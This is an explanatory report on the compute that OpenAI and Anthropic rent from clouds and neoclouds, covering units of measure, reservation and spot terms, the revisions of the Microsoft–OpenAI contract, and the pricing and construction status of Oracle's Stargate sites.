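# Owned and accessible computing power: how OpenAI and Anthropic rent what they train and run on

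## What it means to own, rent or have access to AI chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, own almost none of the hardware on which they build and run their AI models. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and from neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which has its own AI lab. A developer's computing power, which the industry calls "compute", limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve, so analysts and lawmakers want to know how much each company has. For rented hardware, the answer can vary widely depending on what they count. A company may have signed for chips that nobody has installed yet, and it may pay for running chips that it cannot use as it chooses.

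### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most of the arithmetic in training or running a model can be done in parallel, so these chips are far more effective for it than an ordinary computer's central processor, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), and Nvidia sells most of them. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Developers use all of these for research, training, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

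Leading models are too large for one chip to train, so engineers connect many chips by a fast network into a cluster that works on a single job. The largest clusters have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Clusters sit in data centers, which can span several buildings. Epoch AI, a research group whose databases supply many of the public figures on this subject, counts buildings as one AI data center if they run specialised AI chips, stand near each other (usually within 10 kilometers) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings need not share a network, so a very large data center may hold several smaller clusters.

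A bare count of chips tells little, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and an Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100e of AI compute in May 2026. The unit is based on data-sheet speeds and doesn't account for memory, the network between chips, or how much of the peak speed a developer's software reaches.

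Companies more often give the size of a site in gigawatts, a figure that can cover the chips alone, all the IT equipment or the whole site. IT power is the peak draw of the servers, network and storage, without cooling. Epoch AI calculates that in Nvidia's GB200 systems a server draws 1.53 times the power of its chips, the remaining IT equipment raises that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4. A site whose chips draw 100 megawatts therefore has about 174 megawatts of IT power and needs about 244 megawatts from its supplier.

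The amount of compute in a gigawatt of IT power also depends on the chips. The per-chip figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply roughly 690,000 H100e for a gigawatt of H100s and about 1.2 million for a gigawatt of the newer GB200 generation. The cost per gigawatt varies less. Epoch AI estimates it at about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build. Renting spreads that cost over the years in which the chips generate revenue, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025.

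### The parties behind one cluster

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, depends on several other companies. Lancium, a developer of data-center land, leases out the ground and provides the power infrastructure, as the property-news site Bisnow reported. A joint venture of the builder Crusoe and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital constructed the buildings, and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion toward them. Oracle has a long lease on the site but does not own it, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler points out. It does own the chips, which it committed about $40 billion to buy from Nvidia, according to TechSpot. Oracle provides the running machines to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that by November 2026 OpenAI could use about 1.02 million H100e there, on 824 megawatts of IT power.

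Site owner, power supplier, lender, chip owner, cloud operator and user are thus separate roles, though one company may fill several. At Abilene, Oracle both owns the chips and operates the cloud. Microsoft's cloud includes some chips it doesn't own, which it rents from neoclouds and rents out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. Public counts of ownership leave out some of these distinctions. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria, and a site with several co-owners may appear under one name.

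CoreWeave borrows to buy GPUs for a particular customer and pledges both the GPUs and the customer's contract as security, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the company. It draws the loan in stages as it builds, and the customer's payments clear the debt by the time the contract ends. An AI developer that rents this way never owns the chips, but CoreWeave can borrow to buy them because the developer has promised to pay. If CoreWeave defaulted, the lender would have a claim on machines that the developer was using.

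### Forms of access, from most control to least

Ownership gives the most control over chips. Unless a lender or co-owner has a say, an owner can move its chips from research to serving customers overnight, rent them out or sell them, all without giving notice. The owner also bears the loss when chips sit idle or go out of date. Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI.

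Under a hardware lease, the chips stay on the lessor's books, but the developer holds them and directs their use for the whole term. The lessor gets them back when the term ends, or earlier if the developer breaches the lease. The developer may have to find the building, power and staff itself. Anthropic has begun to move in this direction with plans for its own data centers, according to a report on its filing for a stock-market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

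Most of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use is multi-year reserved capacity. The cloud company owns and maintains the machines and reserves them for one customer, who decides what runs on them. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its average contract length rose from four years to five during the year, and contracts start either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. The usual terms are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. Google's published reservations work the same way, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*. Google Cloud's *About Cloud TPU reservations* lists terms of one to three years, sold through its sales staff, at 30 to 55 percent below the hourly list price. During the term, the provider ordinarily cannot give the chips to another customer, and the customer cannot return them. However,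 the largest contracts are negotiated privately and can include unpublished terms that let either side leave early.

Customers can reserve chips for short, fixed periods. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, calls these reservations Capacity Blocks. Customers can book a block up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel it, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A block lasts from one to 182 days, and its price depends on supply and demand on the day of booking. AWS starts shutting down the customer's machines 30 minutes before the block ends (60 for the largest machines) to clean them for the next customer, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Google's equivalent covers up to 80 machines for up to 90 days. Google also offers flex-start, in which the customer waits until chips are free and then keeps them for up to seven days without interruption.

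These schemes provide far fewer chips than a frontier developer needs. AWS lets one organisation hold at most 256 machines in Capacity Blocks on any date. Its large H100 servers have eight chips each, so an organisation using them could hold at most 2,048 chips, or about 2 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster.

On-demand capacity needs no booking. If a machine is free, the customer pays by use at the list price and keeps the machine until they choose to stop. Google gives an hour's warning before it stops a standard GPU machine for maintenance. A customer who releases a machine in the evening is not guaranteed another in the morning. Google offers only its general-purpose machines on demand, not its tightly connected ones.

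Spot capacity is leftover computing power that a cloud company rents out at a steep discount (up to 91 percent at Google) but can take back at any time. By default, Google gives no advance notice, only a shutdown period of up to 30 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*. Customers can request 120 seconds' notice, a feature still in preview. Google offers no service guarantee for these machines and does not let customers see why it took one back. AWS normally gives two minutes' notice, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* explains that the company reclaims machines mainly to use them for something else, but also when the spot price rises above the customer's maximum.

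Developers have the least control over the chips in partner-hosted inference, where a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud's own customers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon does it with Claude on Bedrock. The cloud company decides how many chips to use for the model. Epoch AI warns that the developer may be unable to move any of them to research, even when it earns revenue from them. Paying for the chips doesn't necessarily give the developer control over them either. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales of Claude, while OpenAI has not paid for Microsoft's.

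### Which work can run on which chips

The differences in notice matter because some of the main kinds of AI work tolerate interruption much better than others. Large training runs are mostly synchronous, which means that each chip computes its share of a step and none can start the next step until all of them have exchanged results. If one machine drops out, the others stall, and the run usually has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

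Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company takes back each machine once every thousand days on average. A job on one machine would run for nearly three years, on average, before an interruption, but a synchronous job on 2,000 machines would lose about two a day, and each loss would halt all the others. Real withdrawals are probably more disruptive, since they are likely to cluster when many other customers want chips. A spare machine in another building is little help, because the chips must be close together to exchange data quickly. So Google Cloud steers customers training large models to reservations, which give them exclusive use of machines placed close together. It does not offer its A4X machines, which use Nvidia's GB200 chips, through spot or flex-start.

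Other work can stop and start. When a developer scores a model on 50,000 test questions, each answer is independent of the others, so losing a few machines slows the job without ending it. AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* gives the standard advice, which is to split the work into small tasks or save checkpoints often, and to keep the results somewhere that will survive the loss of the machine. Some training can also run this way, depending on how much work a restart would lose, and Google lists fault-tolerant distributed training among the uses of spot machines.

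The load on a service for customers rises and falls through the day, and users will not wait an hour for a chip to come free. The operator needs enough guaranteed capacity for ordinary traffic, and may add on-demand machines at the peak. AWS recommends standing reservations, which the customer holds without an end date, for business-critical applications. When traffic falls at night, a developer with the right to reassign its reserved chips can use the spare ones for research that can be interrupted. It cannot do this with chips on which a partner hosts its model.

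### Owned, contracted, delivered and accessible

An imaginary lab owns no compute but has signed contracts for 10 arbitrary units, which is its contracted capacity. Cloud companies have so far switched on and handed over 3 units, its delivered capacity. Half a unit of that runs the lab's model for a cloud company's own customers, and the lab cannot redirect it. The remaining 2.5 units, which the lab may use for its own research and products, are its accessible compute. A newspaper that adds up the lab's announcements will report 10 units and a table of chip owners will show none, but the 2.5 accessible units determine what the lab can train or serve this month.

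The difference between 0 and 10 depends on which company's balance sheet the chips are on. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Construction accounts for the gap between 10 and 3. Someone has to finish the building, connect the power and install the machines. Installation alone can take months. CoreWeave once needed about three months from delivery of its hardware to the first revenue from it, though it later cut this to weeks. In early 2025 overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months after the servers had arrived, according to Epoch AI. Long contracts widen the gap further. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's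 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion, or about 8 percent, fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Dollars due are only a rough guide to chips delivered, but most of what Anthropic has signed for is clearly years away.

The last half unit is the hardest for an outsider to see, because those chips are running the lab's model. Accessible compute also includes compute the lab isn't using, so if our lab leaves some of its 2.5 units idle over a weekend, it still has access to all 2.5.

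Counting the chips a company owns can overstate the computing power its AI lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers, the largest data-center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), hold over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that Google, Meta and SpaceX own a great deal that their AI labs do not use. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and its lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with search and other products. Meta also needs chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. SpaceX rents one whole data center to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to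 Google, even though Google owns more AI chips than any other company. Epoch AI notes that each user's share of a site is often secret, even where satellite images show every building.

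## OpenAI and Microsoft: from exclusive supplier to one of several

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier from 2019 until January 2025, so OpenAI's accessible compute could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing and able to expand it. The two companies then loosened the terms three times in fifteen months. OpenAI now rents from several of Microsoft's competitors, though it still buys a great deal from Microsoft.

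### A single supplier, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2019) announced that the companies would develop supercomputing technology for Azure together, and that it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new AI technology to market. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described the supply arrangement most clearly, writing that Microsoft would become "our exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). Neither company said how much compute the agreement covered or when it would end.

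Brockman also explained that OpenAI wanted the deal because its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. The most obvious way to pay for that was to build a product, but this would have changed the organisation's focus, so OpenAI chose to license some of its technology instead.

Within a year, Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Azure with OpenAI, for OpenAI's sole use. Microsoft said in 2020 that the machine had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Because it was a single system on one fast network, it suited large synchronous training runs.

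The January 2023 extension kept the exclusivity. Azure would power all of OpenAI's workloads "across research, products and API services", according to Microsoft (2023). The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. Microsoft also promised to spend more on supercomputers for OpenAI's research. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and OpenAI would soon need many more chips to serve its users.

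By June 2024 Azure's own data centers were not enough for OpenAI. Oracle (2024) announced that it, Microsoft and OpenAI would extend the Azure AI platform onto Oracle's cloud "to provide additional capacity" for OpenAI. OpenAI would still use Microsoft's platform, but the platform would run partly on Oracle's hardware, so Azure could formally remain the exclusive cloud while a competitor supplied some of the machines. The Decoder reported OpenAI's clarification that the Oracle machines would handle inference and "other needs", while all pre-training of its frontier models, the longest and largest stage of training, would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

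### How exclusivity and a right of first refusal limit supply

An exclusive contract obliges the customer to buy from one seller. Suppose a lab wants 5 units of compute this year, but its exclusive supplier will provide only 3 because it is short of power or chips, has promised them to other customers, or doubts that the lab will still need them in five years. Other cloud companies have 4 units to rent, but the lab cannot get the missing 2 at any price unless its supplier agrees to an exception or rents the extra machines itself, as Microsoft did with Oracle.

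A right of first refusal is looser. The lab may look for other offers, but before accepting one it must give the holder of the right a chance to supply the same capacity, normally on the same terms. If the holder declines, the lab can sign with the rival supplier. In the example, the lab finds a rival willing to provide the missing 2 units, and either the rival or the original supplier provides them, so in principle the lab gets all 5.

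In practice the lab may still get less computing power, or get it later. It has to wait for the holder's answer while other customers compete for the same site or chips. A rival may be reluctant to spend months arranging land, power and loans for a deal that the holder can take over at the last moment. Rivals may also expect to win only the contracts the holder thinks are bad business, and so bid cautiously or stay away. A holder could also match an offer on price and then deliver more slowly. How much any of this affected OpenAI is unknown, because the companies did not publish how long Microsoft had to respond or whether it had to match a rival's delivery date.

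Exclusive hosting is a further restriction, and it outlasted the limits on suppliers. A lab may be free to rent chips anywhere but still have to serve a certain product from one company's cloud. It can then use chips outside that cloud for research, but not to relieve a shortage of computing power for that product.

### Three revisions, 2025 to 2026

On January 21, 2025, the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. In *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*, Microsoft (2025) also announced a "new, large Azure commitment" by OpenAI, without giving its size, and said it had approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". That approval allowed Stargate, OpenAI's program of new data centers, and later direct contracts with Oracle.

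The emphasis on training reversed the June 2024 arrangement, in which OpenAI put inference on outside hardware and kept its largest training runs on Microsoft's. Seven months later, Microsoft accepted outside capacity mainly for training and research, and kept the API on Azure. One plausible reason, though neither company gave it, is that Microsoft earned money whenever a customer used OpenAI's models through Azure, while a training cluster is expensive and brings in nothing until the model is finished.

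The October 2025 revision came with OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27 percent. According to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), published on October 28, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy "an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of what it had already promised to spend.

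The $250 billion is contracted capacity only in the loosest sense, because the announcement gave no schedule, no number of chips or gigawatts, and no account of what OpenAI owes if Microsoft delivers late or OpenAI's needs change. Microsoft's contracted commercial revenue not yet earned rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the quarter the companies signed, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. Much of that increase presumably came from OpenAI, though the total covers all of Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. At that rate, OpenAI would take more than ten years to spend $250 billion.

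Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, and this soon became awkward. On February 27, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in OpenAI, including $50 billion from Amazon, and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI also planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it could commit to compute elsewhere but that Azure remained the only host for its "stateless" API, which keeps no memory of earlier requests. Even requests that arose from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. OpenAI could therefore rent Amazon's chips in bulk but not use them to host this API, one of its main products.

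That restriction lasted two more months. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot provide what they need and chooses not to. Directions on Microsoft thought the new terms seemed to officially approve what OpenAI was already doing with Amazon and Google. That is fair for renting chips, which OpenAI had been free to do since October, but opening the API to other clouds was new. The April announcement did not mention the $250 billion. Six months later, the French news site 24matins still listed it among OpenAI's planned purchases, in *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

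### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft gave up control over OpenAI's supply of computing power much sooner than it gave up its other rights. Each of its three announcements listed the rights it kept. Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Brockman described in 2019 as a system able to master more fields than any one human, to world-expert level.

| Revision | Rights to OpenAI's technology | Hosting | Revenue share |
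|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Use in Microsoft's products, through 2030 | API only on Azure, through 2030 | Payments in both directions, through 2030 |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; confidential research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever is first | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national-security customers; other products on any cloud | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |
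| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive | Azure first, any cloud allowed | OpenAI pays through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

The revenue share made it easier for Microsoft to let OpenAI go elsewhere. According to the February 2026 joint statement, the arrangement had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft could therefore earn money from OpenAI's sales on a competitor's hardware without paying for that hardware. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it sold.

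Microsoft's partner-hosted inference on Azure also relies on the license. Anyone comparing developers has to decide whether to count the chips it uses as OpenAI's compute. The April terms also removed the link between the revenue share and AGI, so the date OpenAI's payments stop no longer depends on a panel's judgment of its technology.

### Shortage and the risk of building too much

OpenAI complained throughout that it had too little compute. "We all need more compute," its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in London in March 2025. In January 2026, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called compute the scarcest resource in AI and wrote that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster since 2023 if it had had more. But she also acknowledged that OpenAI has to commit years in advance and at times has more capacity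 than its users need. Her answer was to keep OpenAI's balance sheet light by "partnering rather than owning", to write flexibility into contracts, and to commit money in stages as demand appears.

Microsoft's accounts give an idea of what it costs to own the kind of hardware OpenAI rents. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, puts the original cost of its servers, network equipment and software at $215.9 billion in June 2026, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment and buildings losing value, rose from $22.0 billion to $34.3 billion. Microsoft attributed the higher costs of its cloud segment to AI infrastructure built "to support growing customer demand". It also gave this investment as one reason the gross margin of its cloud business fell from 69 percent to 66 percent over the year.

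These figures cover all of Microsoft's customers and its own products, but they help explain why it might decline to build everything OpenAI asked for. Axios made this argument in *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of new capacity a year, far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. By comparison, all the property and equipment Microsoft held in June 2026, including land and offices, had cost $432 billion. The right to match every rival's offer would be worth little to Microsoft if it did not want to match most of them.

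The $250 billion commitment protects Microsoft against overbuilding only as far as OpenAI can pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Prior. If demand for ChatGPT fell sharply, OpenAI would have less money for its bills just when Microsoft had spare chips, and other AI companies might not want them.

### OpenAI's capacity under the changing terms

Friar's January 2026 post also gives the best public measure of what OpenAI obtained under these contracts. She put its compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She didn't give a date within each year, but these are probably year-end levels, because she set them beside annualised revenue, which is a rate at one moment.

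| End of year | OpenAI's compute | Growth over the year | Supply terms during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | not given | Azure exclusive |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3 times | Azure exclusive, partly on Oracle hardware from June |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 3.2 times | Right of first refusal until late October, then none |

Exclusivity did not stop OpenAI from growing, since its capacity tripled in 2024, when all of its cloud supply still came through Azure. OpenAI added much more capacity in 2025, about 1.3 gigawatts compared with 0.4 in 2024, but the yearly addition would rise under any contract if capacity kept tripling.

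The similar growth rates do not mean that the change of terms made no difference. The early figures are too coarse. If 0.2 and 0.6 gigawatts are rounded to the nearest tenth, capacity could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024. Gigawatts also understate the growth in computing power when newer chips replace older ones.

Timing is a bigger problem. Data centers take a year or more to plan and build, so much of the capacity OpenAI switched on in 2025 probably came from decisions made under the old terms. Contracts it signed after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended in October could have added little or nothing by December. They should affect the capacity delivered in 2026 and later. Friar also did not divide the totals by supplier, so they do not show how much of the 1.3 gigawatts came from Microsoft.

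Above all, nobody can observe what OpenAI would have had without the restrictions. Friar notes that revenue and compute each rose roughly tenfold in two years, and infers that compute was holding revenue back. But she also writes that revenue pays for the next round of compute, which would make the two rise together even if compute were not limiting revenue.

### Did exclusivity hold OpenAI back?

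The case that exclusivity served both companies is strongest for the early years. In 2019, OpenAI had no ChatGPT and little revenue, and it needed a partner that would pay for very large machines before anyone knew whether they would be useful. A supercomputer designed for one customer is risky to build if that customer can leave for a cheaper cloud a year later, and exclusivity reduced that risk for Microsoft. OpenAI got a system it had helped to design. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2020 that OpenAI had worked out what its "dream system" would be, and that Microsoft was then able to build it.

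Microsoft benefited from the arrangement in other ways besides collecting rent. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said the work for OpenAI was improving computers, networks and data centers across Azure, and Microsoft offered other customers the same kinds of chips and networks. Later it could sell OpenAI's models on terms no other cloud company had, which helped its cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg.

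The case against rests mainly on events from 2024 onward. Microsoft turned to Oracle, a competitor, for extra machines for OpenAI, which it had little reason to do if Azure could have supplied them in time. The first revision followed seven months later, and each revision gave OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers, which it quickly did. By August 2026, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), its partners included AWS, CoreWeave and Oracle for cloud capacity, and AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras for chips. Friar called Microsoft's compute "foundational" to OpenAI's growth, but argued that having several suppliers keeps prices down and lets OpenAI match each kind of work to the hardware that does it best. An exclusive customer would lack both advantages even if its supplier always had enough capacity.

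However, OpenAI's contract may not have caused its shortage. Friar said that "all" needed more compute, and if chips were scarce everywhere, OpenAI would have had to outbid other companies for them even without exclusivity. Some of the chips it might have obtained from another cloud in 2024 may have reached it anyway through Azure's arrangement with Oracle. Exclusivity probably helped OpenAI until about 2023 and then left it with less capacity than it could otherwise have had, but the public figures aren't enough to estimate how much less.

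OpenAI's spending at Microsoft since then also suggests that it wanted more compute than Microsoft alone would supply. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, 24matins reported in October 2026. That was nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and about two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the year to June. Part of it is OpenAI's revenue share, and part may be purchases that OpenAI had already promised to make, but OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than ever while also renting from Microsoft's competitors. If the old contract had mainly forced OpenAI to buy from Microsoft what it would rather have bought elsewhere, one might expect Microsoft's sales to OpenAI to have stalled once the contract loosened.

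## OpenAI and Oracle: from a signed contract to working chips

OpenAI's largest announced supply contract is with Oracle. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it would buy $300 billion of computing infrastructure from Oracle over roughly five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). The two companies planned 4.5 gigawatts of data centers to provide it. The contract starts in 2027, according to TechSpot, which cited the Wall Street Journal. It made up most of the $317 billion of new business Oracle had recently booked, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact*.

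OpenAI had announced the 4.5 gigawatts that July as an addition to Abilene, where Oracle was already installing chips. So the chips OpenAI now uses at Abilene are probably from an earlier order, and OpenAI may not yet have received any of the 4.5 gigawatts. Oracle does not separate the earlier order from the 4.5 gigawatts in its public statements.

### The price of a gigawatt-year

The reported terms imply a price for having one gigawatt of chips for one year:

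$300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 gigawatts ≈ $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year

OpenAI's spending in 2025 gives a similar figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. If capacity rose evenly, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts and cost $13.0 billion per gigawatt-year. If it rose by a steady percentage, it averaged about 1.13 gigawatts and cost $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year. The close match may be partly luck, since OpenAI's capacity total may include chips that Microsoft ran at its own expense.

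The $13.3 billion figure is based on all 4.5 gigawatts running for the full five years. If capacity instead rose evenly from zero to 4.5 gigawatts over the first two years, OpenAI would get 18 gigawatt-years rather than 22.5. It would then pay $16.7 billion for each gigawatt-year if it still spent the whole $300 billion by the end of the fifth year.

The price per gigawatt also depends on whether the contract's 4.5 gigawatts refer to IT power or to whole sites. Oracle will own the chips at four Stargate sites besides Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that these four will draw 6.9 gigawatts in total. That is roughly 5 gigawatts of IT power, close to the contract's 4.5, so the contract probably counts IT power. If it counts whole sites, the price per gigawatt of IT power is nearer $19 billion.

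Newer chips provide more computing power per gigawatt. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.24 million H100e at Abilene. The projections in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* imply about 2.6 million at Oracle's next campus, in neighboring Shackelford County. At $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, one H100e would cost about $10,800 a year at Abilene and about $5,200 at Shackelford.

Over five years, OpenAI would pay Oracle about $67 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and equip. The other $29 billion has to cover electricity, repairs, staff, interest and Oracle's profit. Oracle would still have the chips at the end of the five years, though they would be several years old.

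### From an empty site to the first payment

The work starts with land and power. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists Vantage Data Centers as the developer and operator at Shackelford, VoltaGrid as its power partner, and OpenAI as the end customer through Oracle. The campus will have 1.4 gigawatts of IT power and 2.58 gigawatts of generating capacity, with no public plans for a grid connection. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which Epoch AI thinks will probably save time but raise costs. If the generators arrive late, the developer and its power partner will likely lose money first, and OpenAI will wait longer for its chips.

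At sites that do use the grid, a canceled project could leave other customers paying for power lines that nobody needs. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, OpenAI has promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, and in November 2026 it added "financial assurances" against cancellations and delays.

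The developer usually borrows much of the construction cost and collects rent only when it hands over a building, so it carries the risk of delays and overruns. Its lenders rely on Oracle's promise to rent, and they can lose money before anyone defaults. Dubitsky (2026), a critic of Oracle's finances, reports in *AI Patient Zero* that an $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. A lender who sold at that price would lose about a tenth of what it was owed.

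Once a building is ready, Oracle owes rent whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. In its quarterly filing for November 2025, Oracle listed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reportedly for five years. For the remaining ten years or more, Oracle will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take its place.

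Oracle also has to buy the chips. It told investors in September 2025 that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on data center equipment, and little on land or buildings, according to AllMind AI's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Oracle passes on some of the risk of owning chips by letting customers bring their own to its data centers, as The Stack reported, and by having others pay in advance. Between June and August 2026, customer prepayments reduced Oracle's outlay on capital projects from $28.45 billion to a net $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The published total does not show how much of the prepayments came from OpenAI.

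Oracle then has to install the chips. At Abilene, it began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully running in late September. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, but in late April Oracle reported only 200 megawatts in operation, about the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth started running in late May. Until a building is running, the expensive machines in it earn Oracle nothing. One Abilene building has 103 megawatts of IT power, so at $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, each month of delay would postpone about $114 million of revenue.

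Before accepting a cluster, a customer normally tests the machines both individually and together, since a faulty network can ruin a large training run. Oracle and OpenAI have not published their acceptance tests, the penalties for late delivery or the conditions under which either side could leave. Payments on such contracts ordinarily start with acceptance. Oracle's main risk before then is losing money on late buildings and faulty racks, and afterwards it is that OpenAI might not pay its bills for the full five years.

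### Abilene and the other sites

Abilene is the most advanced Stargate site. On September 10, 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, and that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Epoch AI estimates the campus at 824 megawatts, assuming that the last two buildings were running by November 1. But on November 20 Oracle called Abilene "nearly complete", so the last quarter of that capacity may have arrived later than Epoch AI estimated.

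The table combines Epoch AI's survey of April 2026 with later reports. The power figures are for whole sites, including cooling.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned power | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | First racks due within weeks of November 20, 2026 |
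| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction, completion projected for late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations in early 2026, completion projected for late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations in early 2026, completion projected for late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building due by October 2026, completion projected for late 2028 |
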